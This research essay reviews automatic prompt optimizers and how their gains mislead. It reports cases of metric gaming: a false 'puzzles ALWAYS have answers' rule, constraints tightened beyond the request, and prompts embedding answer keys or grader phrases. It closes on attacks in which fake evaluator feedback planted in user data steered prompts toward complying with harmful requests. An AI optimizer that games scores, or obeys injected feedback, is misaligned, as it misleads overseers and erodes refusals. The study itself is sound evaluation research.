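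One optimized prompt that did unusually well on these puzzles contained the line "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", which is false. But "unknown" is rarely the right answer, and the target model is usually wrong when it gives it. A rule against saying "unknown" therefore helps more often than it hurts. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking.

The rule began with a mistake by another model. In some of the team's runs, the optimizer model saw the correct answer next to the target model's answer. In this run it saw only the comments of a critic model, which graded each answer from 0 to 100 without being given the solution. The correct answers helped to improve the critic's own prompt, but they never reached the optimizer model directly. The logs show how the rule developed:

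1. The target model answered "unknown" for everyone in a batch of three puzzles.
2. The critic gave one of these answers a score of 0 and stated that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth. In fact, the clues don't settle the status of one of them.
3. The optimizer's first call, which comments on the outputs, concluded that the target model gave up too easily. This was fair, but the call added that the puzzles are designed to have definitive answers.
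4. The second call recommended stressing this in the prompt.
5. The third call wrote it in, with a warning to avoid concluding "unknown" prematurely. Two rewrites later, the claim had gained the word "ALWAYS", and any temptation to answer "unknown" had become a "STRONG SIGNAL" to dig deeper.

The later steps look reasonable given the critic's comments. An engineer who read only the last few log entries would find a sensible explanation for the rule and might not notice that it was based on an error.

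To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Melcer and colleagues divided it into eight sections. They tested the prompt with each section removed in turn, then each section alone, running every version five times on the test set. The third section, which contains the rule, stood out.

That result ties the effect to the third section, but not to any one sentence in it. The section also has sound advice, such as to assume that a person is lying and see whether a contradiction follows. Claims similar to the false rule also appear near the end of the prompt, so deleting the third section didn't fully remove the rule. Some further evidence suggests that the rule itself mattered. When the optimizer model could see the correct answers, it usually wrote a milder, more accurate instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The target model often followed this only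 partly, gave up early and scored lower.

Suppose, for example, that "unknown" is the correct answer to 10 of 100 puzzles, and that the model gives this answer 40 times, 8 of them correctly. It also solves 50 of the 90 puzzles that have a definite answer, so its accuracy is 58%. If the prompt bans "unknown", the model loses those 8 correct answers. But if it tries harder and solves half of the 32 puzzles it had wrongly marked "unknown", it gains 16, and accuracy rises to 66%. The model now also gives a confident wrong answer to all 10 puzzles that can't be solved.

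A held-out test from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because "unknown" is just as rare there. Balanced accuracy would reveal it, because it measures accuracy separately for each kind of answer and then averages the results. In the example, accuracy on the unsolvable puzzles falls from 80% to zero while accuracy on the others rises from 56% to 73%, so balanced accuracy falls from 68% to 37%.

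Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used balanced accuracy on a task with a similar weakness, classifying online comments as toxic or harmless. They tested 36 prompts; 25 came from optimizers and 11 were one-line edits that made the seed prompt more or less strict. Compared with the seed, 31 of the 36 significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever class it handled worse. None significantly improved balanced accuracy, and five lowered it. Most of the prompts changed how readily the model labels comments toxic, without making it better at telling the two kinds apart.

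Melcer and colleagues picked their prompt because it scored so well, so we can't tell from it how often optimizers find rules like this one. Training with a critic that grades from 0 to 100 didn't reliably help. When the optimizer accepted every rewrite, runs with the critic did significantly worse than runs with the correct answers (p = 0.0010). When it kept only rewrites that raised the validation score, runs with the critic seemed to do better, but this result came from five runs and narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance. Plausibly, the critic's errors produced some odd instructions, and the optimizer kept the ones that raised the validation score.

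### Prompts that change the task

In a second kind of gaming, the optimizer makes the task stricter than the user asked for. Singhal and colleagues found this on the 148 writing tasks of IFEval-Hard, where the optimizer rewrites user requests rather than system prompts. It rewrites each request separately, such as one to write a short blog post in under 300 words, and a program then checks the model's output against the original constraints.

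In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other prompts limited a reply to 200 words when the limit was 300, or banned words that the request allowed. One request was for a newspaper ad of under 200 words that used "unfortunately" three to five times. The rewritten version allowed at most 150 words and exactly three uses, none at the start of a sentence. Another request was for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a set phrase as its last line. TextGrad's version, the 4,002-character prompt mentioned earlier, also banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters, so "café" had to be written "cafe".

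The scoring encourages such safety margins. A prompt passed only if all 20 of its outputs met every constraint, so a prompt whose outputs each have a 95% chance of doing so passes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Language models often miscount, so aiming for 65 sentences is a sensible way to get at least 50.

The output still satisfies what the user asked for, so this is much milder than telling a model that every puzzle can be solved. But the model can no longer write a 52-sentence story or a 290-word post, though either would have been acceptable, and the metric doesn't measure this loss. The rewritten request is also a misleading record of what anyone wanted, because an auditor who used it as a specification would conclude that someone needed exactly 65 sentences.

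Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether each prompt added restrictions, beyond the official criteria, that made passing easier. Only restrictions on structure or format counted. They ran the judge three times on each prompt and took the majority verdict.

| Prompts | Flagged by the judge | Passed all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | None, by construction |
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
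| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

No optimizer had edited the original requests, so the 12.8% is best read as a false-alarm rate. One flagged request was for startup ideas for developing regions and included the sentence "Make sure the response is in English." The judge flagged it because English wasn't among the official criteria.

We can roughly correct for false alarms by assuming that the judge catches all real gaming and wrongly flags 12.8% of the prompts that have none. The real rate would then be (0.86 − 0.128)/(1 − 0.128), or about 84%, for TextGrad and about 28% for PrefPO. But TextGrad's prompts were much longer, and the judge had instructions to check every line, so its false alarm rate on them was probably higher. Nobody compared the judge's decisions with those of human readers. Its three votes all matched for 83% to 91% of the optimized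 prompts, but it could have made the same mistake each time. The difference between the two optimizers is large enough that it is probably real.

It's less clear how much the gaming helped. TextGrad's prompts passed slightly more often than PrefPO's, but the margins of error overlap. In the examples Singhal and colleagues show, the minimal version of PrefPO did at least as well without changing the constraints. Across all 148 tasks, the minimal version passed less often, but it differs from the other methods in other ways besides its rate of gaming.

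PrefPO's standard instructions already told the optimizer model to keep the core task "exactly the same", but that wasn't enough to prevent gaming. Singhal and colleagues suspect that PrefPO leads to less gaming than TextGrad because it rewrites only the losing prompt of each pair, so changes have fewer chances to build on one another. They haven't tested this explanation.

### An answer key that earned nothing

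*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the most blatant cheating. The agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. One model call, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates research to another, the researcher. GEPA optimized the system prompts of both, with GPT-5.4 as the target model and GPT-5.5 as the optimizer model.

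The metric combined an answer check with four measures of citation quality:

reward = answer × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

The answer term is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores 0. The other terms measure whether the cited links work, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. For example, a correct report with working links and proper numbering scores 0.79 if only 80% of its sources are relevant and 50% of its claims are supported.

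There were 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one group. In the main run, the best pair of prompts raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, but raised the test score by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781.

The winning prompts contained sections titled "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which listed training questions word for word with their answers and source links. These sections took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's, or roughly 1,700 of the 3,600 words in the two prompts combined. The answers included the number of languages one model supports and the date of a central bank's policy.

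Other searches have copied material from their benchmarks. Gao and colleagues, whose method competes with GEPA, inspected prompts from both methods and concluded that GEPA's prompts contain memorized material. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that grew from 5 lines to 195. The prompt names individual tasks and gives details of how they are checked. For a statistics task, it quotes phrases such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL" that the checking program looks for in the output. An agent could print such a phrase without doing the statistics, although the prompt doesn't tell it to. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), an unconstrained search came to favor guidelines that leaked the reference answer.

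GEPA can keep copied answers because it accepts or rejects whole prompts. In Lumer and colleagues' run, the first accepted rewrite contained both useful rules about citations and an answer key. The rules raised the score, so GEPA kept the answer key too. *P^2O* gives a reason to expect GEPA to discard copied answers, which is that answers to training questions don't help on separate validation questions. That reasoning is right about a prompt that contains only answers, but not about one that also contains useful rules.

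The validation tasks covered different topics, so the copied answers couldn't have raised the validation score by supplying solutions. The share of memorized text rose with the score across the seven candidates (r = 0.83), but only because GEPA kept adding both rules and answers in the same series of rewrites. The validation score doesn't measure whether the copied answers help when the memorized questions come up again, which is the more interesting question.

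To find out, Lumer and colleagues ran the seed and the winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The winning prompts scored 0.090 higher than the seed, about the same as their gain on unrelated topics. The seed and the winning prompts both got about 92% of the answers right. The gain was no larger for training topics whose answers appeared in the prompts than for the others.

On 96 new questions about the same topics, the gain was 0.071 where the prompts contained memorized answers and 0.154 where they didn't. Lumer and colleagues take this as a sign that the memorized answers slightly hurt performance, but each group had only 48 questions and the agent tried each question once.

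Having the answer key didn't help the agent because it already found most of the answers by searching, and some of the key's entries didn't match the benchmark's own answers. Most of the available improvement was in the citations, where the reward depends on what each source says.

The finding is a little less certain than it sounds. The published figures imply that the difference between two prompts on one task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 over 24 tasks. The answer key could therefore have contributed modestly to the gain of 0.090, though there is no sign of a large contribution.

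Even useless benchmark answers in a prompt can do harm later. If the central bank sets a new date for its policy, the prompt will still contain the old date, and everyone may have forgotten it's there.

### What produced the real gain

Lumer and colleagues also deleted the answer key and two citation examples that gave away answers. This left a set of rules to put the answer first, support each claim with its own citation, check that the cited page contains the claim, cite only pages in the collection, and number the sources in order. They then compared three versions on 100 of the test tasks.

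| Prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Seed | 0.684 |
| Optimized, answers deleted | 0.731 |
| Optimized, complete | 0.767 |

The edited prompts, which kept only the rules, retained 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%. The answers did not necessarily supply the other 43%. With 100 tasks, chance could easily explain both the difference between the complete and edited prompts (95% interval from −0.021 to 0.096) and the difference between the edited prompts and the seed (−0.011 to 0.106). Only the complete prompts' gain over the seed is clear. The answers might also have helped indirectly, for instance as examples of what a well-sourced fact looks like.

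The overall improvement is more solid, because it appeared in all three runs with different random seeds:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | 95% interval for the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

The gain also doesn't seem specific to one company's judges. On 12 test tasks, it was 0.129 with a judge from Anthropic and 0.069 with the OpenAI judges used in the search. This check is very small, but it gives no sign that the OpenAI judges inflated the gain. One drawback of the new rules was that agents that put the answer first sometimes committed to a wrong one where the original agent had hedged.

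Lumer and colleagues then varied the feedback. The standard version gave the optimizer model the agent's score on each part of the metric and the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. Another version gave only the total score. They ran each version twice and scored all the resulting prompts in the same way on 120 test tasks.

| Feedback to the optimizer model | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
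| Itemized | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Itemized, with a coarse three-level score | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Itemized, with scores averaged over three gradings | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

When the optimizer model received only a single number as feedback, one run found no improvement, and the other raised the validation score but did worse on the test. An optimizer told that a source doesn't support a claim can write a rule about checking sources, whereas one told only that the reward was 0.61 has to guess what went wrong. Two runs per version are too few to show that single-number feedback makes prompts worse, but the results suggest that itemized feedback matters more than precise scores. This fits the suspicion that GEPA's lead over reinforcement learning on the document-search tasks came largely from better feedback.

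### How much of a winning score is luck?

If the answer key didn't inflate the validation gain, something else must have made that gain more than twice the test gain. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best prompt from noisy scores, an effect often called the winner's curse. We can check whether that effect is large enough to explain the difference.

Rewards under the seed prompt had a standard deviation of 0.29 across tasks, so the average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.29/√24, or about 0.06. The highest of seven draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. If all seven candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would therefore look about 1.35 × 0.06 ≈ 0.08 better than it was.

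The actual winner scored 0.874 on validation and 0.781 on the test, a drop of 0.093, while the seed prompt rose from 0.672 to 0.702. Together, these changes made the winner's gain over the seed prompt 0.123 smaller on the test than on validation.

The errors weren't independent, because all seven candidates were scored on the same 24 tasks. A hard task lowers every candidate's score, and an error they all share can't help one of them win. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.38 between the seed's and the winner's rewards on the same task. If that holds for every pair of candidates, the error that can affect which one wins is about 0.047 instead of 0.06, and luck adds about 0.064 to the winner's score instead of 0.08.

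The candidates also weren't equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for both complications:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread in the candidates' true quality, e is the error they don't share, and κ is the expected maximum, 1.35 for seven candidates. If the candidates are equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is 0.064, as before. If their true quality varies as much as the error does, the overstatement is still about 0.045. Real differences between prompts reduce the overstatement, but it becomes negligible only when those differences are large compared with the error.

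Lumer and colleagues' gap of 0.123 is nearly twice what the formula predicts for equally good candidates. That is at the top of the range Hu and Tang found for GEPA, whose overstatement, where it was large, was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA repeatedly uses validation scores to decide which prompts to develop, so more of the later prompts derive from ones that scored well by luck. Luck could plausibly account for the whole gap, but 24 tasks are too few to rule out other causes.

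The gap also varied from about 0.03 to 0.16 across the three runs. This much variation would be expected if the gap came from luck, but odd if it came from a fixed benefit of memorization.

Hu and Tang measured the effect directly by scoring GEPA's prompts on 600 held-out questions. The target model was Qwen3.5 4B, and the tasks were classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and school math (GSM8K). With only 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores were far too optimistic:

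| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on 16 validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Basic | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimized | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains were within about 3 points of each other in all five cases. But GEPA didn't find better prompts with the larger validation set. Each full validation pass used 16 times as many rollouts, which left fewer for trying new prompts. A small validation set may therefore be fine for finding a prompt but useless for reporting how good it is.

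MIPROv2, an optimizer that picks from a fixed pool of instructions, did benefit from the larger set. On TREC, its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On Banking77, a validation set of 16 questions suggested that MIPROv2 had gained 5 points, but on held-out questions its prompts scored 1.6 points below the seed.

When researchers compare many prompts and report the best, its gain can be due to luck even on a large test set. Marchenko and Somov estimated how large the best gain would be by chance. They subtracted each prompt's average gain, so that no prompt was better than the seed on average. They then drew thousands of random samples from the test examples and recorded the best gain in each. They scored every prompt on the same sample to preserve the correlation between prompts instead of assuming independence.

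The metric was balanced accuracy for whichever group of examples the model handled worst. On the toxic comments, where the groups were identities such as religions and races, the best of the 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. Chance alone would produce a best gain of 2.7 points on average, so this result is not evidence of improvement. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, and is very likely real (p = 0.014).

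The same kind of metric can also hide a real improvement. On toxic comments in six languages, the seed prompt did worst in Amharic. One GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy in Amharic by a significant 6.1 points. But German then became the worst language, so the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points, which is within the range of chance. A team that looked only at that score would have discarded a prompt that helped Amharic speakers as intended.

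## Do the gains carry over to other tasks and other models?

Usually only part of the gain carries over, and sometimes the optimized prompt does worse than the one it replaced. Testing a prompt on other tasks and models can help a reviewer work out why it succeeds. A useful rule, such as to check each citation against its source, should still help on related tasks and other models, while a prompt that relies on a peculiarity of one model or benchmark should stop helping when that peculiarity is gone.

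The result depends on what changes in the test. This is roughly what we'd expect:

| Why the score rose | New questions, same benchmark | New model, same benchmark | New task, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful rule | Gain remains | Usually remains | Remains if the rule is relevant |
| An artifact of the benchmark | Remains | Often remains | Disappears |
| A quirk of one model | Remains | Disappears | May remain |
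| A lucky validation score | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |

The rule that logic puzzles always have definite answers is false, but it would probably help any model that says "unknown" too often, so it could pass a test on several other models.

Even gibberish prompts can transfer between models, perhaps because models share some quirks. The garbled strings from Melamed and colleagues transferred, and *RLPrompt* (2022) reported a similar result with prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Its prompts learned on small models did as well or better on larger ones, but those learned on large models did much worse on small ones.

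### Harder versions of the same task

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, define a gap between a prompt's error on new tasks and its error on the training examples:

Δ(p; D′) = L(p; D′) − L(p; D)

Here L is the average error of prompt p, D is the training set and D′ is a different set of tasks. Under this definition, a prompt overfits when optimization lowers the training error and widens the gap. This includes some prompts that improve on both sets of tasks. If training error falls from 20% to 10% and error on the new tasks falls from 40% to 35%, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. The error on the new tasks is therefore worth checking as well as the gap. The generalization bounds discussed earlier don't cover this case, because they assume that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

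Fu and colleagues blame long prompts full of narrow rules, and express the problem as:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is its average relevance across possible inputs. In a counting task, "list each item before counting" has a scope near 1, and "count tomatoes as vegetables" has a scope near 0. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 would have an inefficiency of 180. Scope is hard to measure, so a language model instead judges whether each edit made the rules narrower.

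Their optimizer, TextReg, also sorts each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and discards the patches and style notes. They compared it with TextGrad and a related method, REVOLVE. All three optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. This is how the prompts did on versions with seven objects:

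| Optimizer | Tokens, start to finish | Accuracy, start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 41 → 351 | 42.0 → 39.8 |
| REVOLVE | 41 → 131 | 42.0 → 43.9 |
| TextReg | 41 → 160 | 42.0 → 47.0 |

TextGrad raised accuracy on the three-object puzzles from 91.0% to 92.2% on one task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. So its prompts helped on the tasks it optimized them for and slightly hurt on harder versions. The evidence of harm is not very strong, because accuracy was still 43.2% three steps before the end.

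Fu and colleagues optimized the prompts on Qwen2.5 7B but ran the seven-object test on two other small models, so the test also changed the model. On Llama 3 8B, TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% on the seven-object swap puzzles and TextReg's scored 48.3%. When they optimized the prompts on Llama 3 itself, TextGrad's scored 47.6% and TextReg's scored 50.8%. Most of TextReg's advantage on that task therefore came from its prompts transferring better to a different model, rather than to harder puzzles.

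Sampling more rewrites also brought TextGrad much closer to TextReg. Fu and colleagues had TextGrad generate eight rewrites at each step and had a model choose one, which raised TextGrad's number of optimizer calls to match TextReg's. TextReg's average lead across the five- and seven-object puzzles and four test models fell from 7.0 points to 2.3.

### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at individual edits. They collected 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy runs, on 11 benchmarks and five models, and recorded how accuracy changed from one prompt to the next. They then compared steps that added some feature with steps that didn't, weighting them so that the earlier prompts were similar in length, model, dataset and other respects. Four associations survived correction for the number of tests:

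| What the edit added | Task type | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| Advice to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Math | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

A request for brevity may cut short the reasoning a model needs, which would explain the last result. These edits all look harmless, so a reviewer would probably approve them for any task.

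The math result is less reliable than it looks. Average accuracy on math was already 97%, so an edit could lower it far more than raise it. Most of the effect came from one dataset, MultiArith, where the raw difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Optimizers also tend to add directives after a prompt has failed, and they often change several things at once.

Gong and Wen use word count as a check on the rating for redundant information, but on sequential tasks, adding words was associated with a gain of 9.7 points and adding redundancy with a loss of 6.0. The study gives good reason to think that the same edit can help one task and hurt another, but we can't use it to decide which edits to ban.

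### Is a 28-point loss typical?

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a far larger failure. On 50 hard arithmetic questions, GPT-4o Mini averaged 62.4% with the seed prompt and 34.0% with GEPA's prompts over five runs. Singh attributes the drop to GEPA having only 30 training questions, which let a few related failures push the prompt toward a narrow strategy.

The other numbers in the paper don't fit this explanation well. In the one run with published training scores, GEPA's accuracy on the training questions rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. An overfitted prompt should do much better in training than on the test, but GEPA's scores were close, at 40% in training and 34% on the test. The seed prompt scored 33.3% in training and 62.4% on the test, which is odd. If the two sets were equally hard, a prompt with a true success rate of 62.4% would have about one chance in a thousand of getting ten or fewer of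 30 questions right. Elsewhere Singh gives the seed's accuracy with this model as about 33%, and against that baseline GEPA did no harm. The table of training scores also contains several values of 41.7%, which Singh notes is impossible with 30 questions.

Singh also used a reimplementation of GEPA and ran it for only three rounds. The collapse didn't recur on a set of logic problems, where GEPA matched the seed at 79.2%, or with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 71.1% against about 70% for the seed.

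Other results suggest that GEPA seldom causes a loss as large as 28 points. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran it on eight models, and its largest average loss on new puzzles was 0.24 points. The 28-point loss may come from scoring the seed and the optimized prompts differently. Singh also found, more usefully, that a handwritten prompt for step-by-step math scored 70.0%, higher than every optimizer's final prompt.

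### From two contest problems to a larger model

The prompt that Gao and colleagues trained on two problems from the 2024 AIME contest is a better example of transfer. They optimized it for Qwen3 4B, then tried it on later contests:

| Contest | No optimized prompt | GEPA's prompt | Gao and colleagues' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 62.2 |
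| HMMT, November 2025 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 27.9 | 27.1 | 29.4 |

The same prompt also helped a larger model, Qwen3 30B. The prompt tells the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and intermediate calculations. This is general advice, and it may work mainly by making the model reason at greater length. GEPA's prompt explains how to handle line segments of unit length between the two axes, which is useful for very few problems. It had little effect on performance.

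Training a prompt on a single problem raised the training score but usually didn't help elsewhere. One such prompt lowered AIME 2025 accuracy to 45.0%. The method also helped the smaller Qwen3 1.7B much less, with a best AIME 2025 result 1.4 points above the baseline. All the tests were math contests and all the models came from one family, so the results don't show whether an optimized prompt would help another company's model.

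### Between model families

Lesort and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to other models by taking the best prompt for each of seven models and running it on seven other models, using the same 559 chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

Some prompts carried over to other models much better than others. The prompt optimized on Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, more than with any prompt optimized on DeepSeek itself. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, hurt five of the other seven. The optimizer that produced it wrote prompts made up mostly of worked examples, which perhaps suited Flash Lite better than other models.

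The puzzle gains didn't clearly carry over to actual play either. Lesort and colleagues had three models play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, but none of the three models improved significantly. Puzzles have a winning tactic to find, so advice that helps with them may be less useful in a quiet opening.

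Agrawal and colleagues got better results. Prompts they optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. The HotpotQA prompt gives advice on what to search for next, which should suit many models.

Other studies found mixed results. When *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved optimized prompts from DeepSeek V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the prompts usually still helped, but less, and a few did worse than the starting prompts. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), optimized math prompts generally beat "Let's think step by step" on three models and lost to it on a fourth.

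### When the provider changes the model

A prompt can also end up on a different model when a provider updates its service. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) tested ordinary prompts across updates to OpenAI and other online models, and 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy. More than half of the updates helped some prompts for a task and hurt others, so a prompt that a team had carefully picked as the best may no longer be the best after an update.

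*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions each of GPT-4o and a large Llama model. Behavior got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. For instance, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text easy to skim.

This could be a particular problem for optimized prompts, although these two studies didn't test any. The search selects prompts by their score, so the chosen prompt may not specify a quality that users rely on but the metric doesn't measure. The old model may have supplied that quality by default, and the new one may not.

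Some failures after a model change are unrelated to the prompt's wording. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose models were due for shutdown. Some replacement models rejected the old settings. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application hid the error, and one dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The practical remedy is to rerun the tests. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and that a structured testing procedure cut this to a couple of weeks.

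### How much of the gain is sampling and selection?

Chen's audit suggests that a simpler process can produce most of an optimizer's gain, which gives us less reason to look for the source of poor transfer in the optimizer's special machinery. Chen's method was to sample prompts and keep the best one. It matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 Mini, and on Qwen3 8B it gained 11.0 points to GEPA's 11.4.

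The results on individual tasks depended partly on the number of rollouts. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, giving the simple method six times as many rollouts cut GEPA's lead from 6 points to 1.3. On the fact-checking task HoVer, the simple method did poorly with 620 rollouts, but with about 7,000 it beat GEPA. More rollouts can therefore partly make up for using a simpler method, though they made no difference on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B.

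The audit doesn't show how much each part of the simple method contributes. A modern model may write a good prompt on its first attempt, as Melcer and colleagues suspect, or the benefit may come from choosing among many attempts. Finding out would require comparing the average draft with the selected one on held-out questions.

Results on the privacy benchmark PUPA show how a more complex optimization method can produce a prompt that transfers less well. The simple method's prompt gave one general rule for removing private details and scored 94.1%, while GEPA's longer prompt scored 90.1%. Chen attributes the difference to special exceptions that GEPA drew from its training examples and that didn't suit the test requests. The comparison rests on single runs, but the explanation is plausible.

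### Quirks and ordinary explanations

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) optimized a prompt with GEPA on DeepSeek V3.2 and found that handwritten prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It concludes that the optimized prompt probably captured patterns specific to DeepSeek's architecture. People often interpret a prompt's failure on a new model this way, as a sign that it exploited the old one. That's possible here, but the scores move in steps of 2.8 points, which suggests tests of only 36 questions, and there are simpler explanations.

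*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between model families, while output schemas and provider-specific formatting need adapting. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Phi-3.5 Mini scored 86.8% on simple arithmetic with TextGrad's prompts and 97.0% with a plain request to think step by step. The grader required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but badly formatted.

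The new model may also have less to gain. If it already checks its work, an instruction to do so can't help much.

Models can also react differently to the same sentence. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, removed sentences one at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and measured how each model's confidence changed. Across pairs of models, the median agreement (r²) was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. So a line that matters to one model may have little effect on another, even when both usually give the same answer.

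A failed transfer doesn't by itself show that a prompt exploits a quirk. A tester would also need to run the deletion test described earlier and check that the suspicious line doesn't help on a version of the task without the suspected quirk. The false rule about logic puzzles comes closest to meeting this standard. The transfer failures described here lack this evidence.

Shortening a prompt for one model can make it fail on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to what one model needed, then ran the shortened prompts on five others. Most still worked, but one prompt shortened for Qwen2.5 32B failed on all five.

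## Can the metric or the feedback make a model less safe?

Yes, and this can happen without tampering. In one experiment, a search on harmful requests made a model slightly safer when optimizing for one score and much less safe when optimizing for another. False feedback did more damage. It's less certain whether everyday optimization, with untampered scores on ordinary tasks, weakens a model's refusals, because most evidence concerns notes, skills and workflows rather than system prompts.

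### One reward model, two scores

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran TextGrad for 50 steps, starting from the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4.1 was both the optimizer and the target model. The team took requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and used 100 for the search and 300 for testing. Each step covered ten requests, so the search went through its 100 requests about five times. A classifier, backed by some fixed rules, then judged how often the target model complied with the test requests.

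The metric came from a reward model, which rated other models' replies separately for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. When the search optimized for helpfulness, the compliance rate started at 7% and then stayed at or below 5%. After the first batch of harmful requests, the optimizer model rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. When the search optimized for correctness, compliance peaked at 27%.

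| What guided the search | Starting compliance | Peak | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −0.02 |
| Correctness, same reward model | 8% | 27% | +0.18 |
| Stricter helpfulness score, another reward model | 8% | 24% | +0.16 |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% | +0.48 |
| Helpfulness, with false feedback in user data | 7% | 30% | +0.23 |
| The same, with user data marked off | 7% | 15% | +0.07 |
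| Correctness, with false feedback in user data | 8% | 56% | +0.48 |

Zhao and colleagues think the first helpfulness score partly measures harmlessness, so a polite refusal still scores well. That's plausible, but they infer it from how the searches turned out. A more direct test would be to rate a set of refusals and a set of harmful replies with each score and compare the results. A developer could do this in an afternoon, before running any search.

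### False feedback

An attacker who controls the score can do more harm. Zhao and colleagues told the optimizer model to improve helpfulness but gave it a harmfulness score. The most harmful prompt it produced included an instruction to ignore internal safety protocols. Trace reached a peak of 53%, nearly the same as TextGrad, although the two optimizers work quite differently. The researchers consider this a realistic threat where companies get scores from outside services or human labelers.

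Some attackers wouldn't need access to the score. A company may optimize on customer conversations that its engineers can't read for privacy reasons, and customers can write whatever they like. In an attack of this kind, the user data contained text that imitated the evaluator's feedback and gave high marks to harmful requests. The optimizer model apparently treated it as real feedback. Combined with the correctness score, this attack did as much damage as controlling the score.

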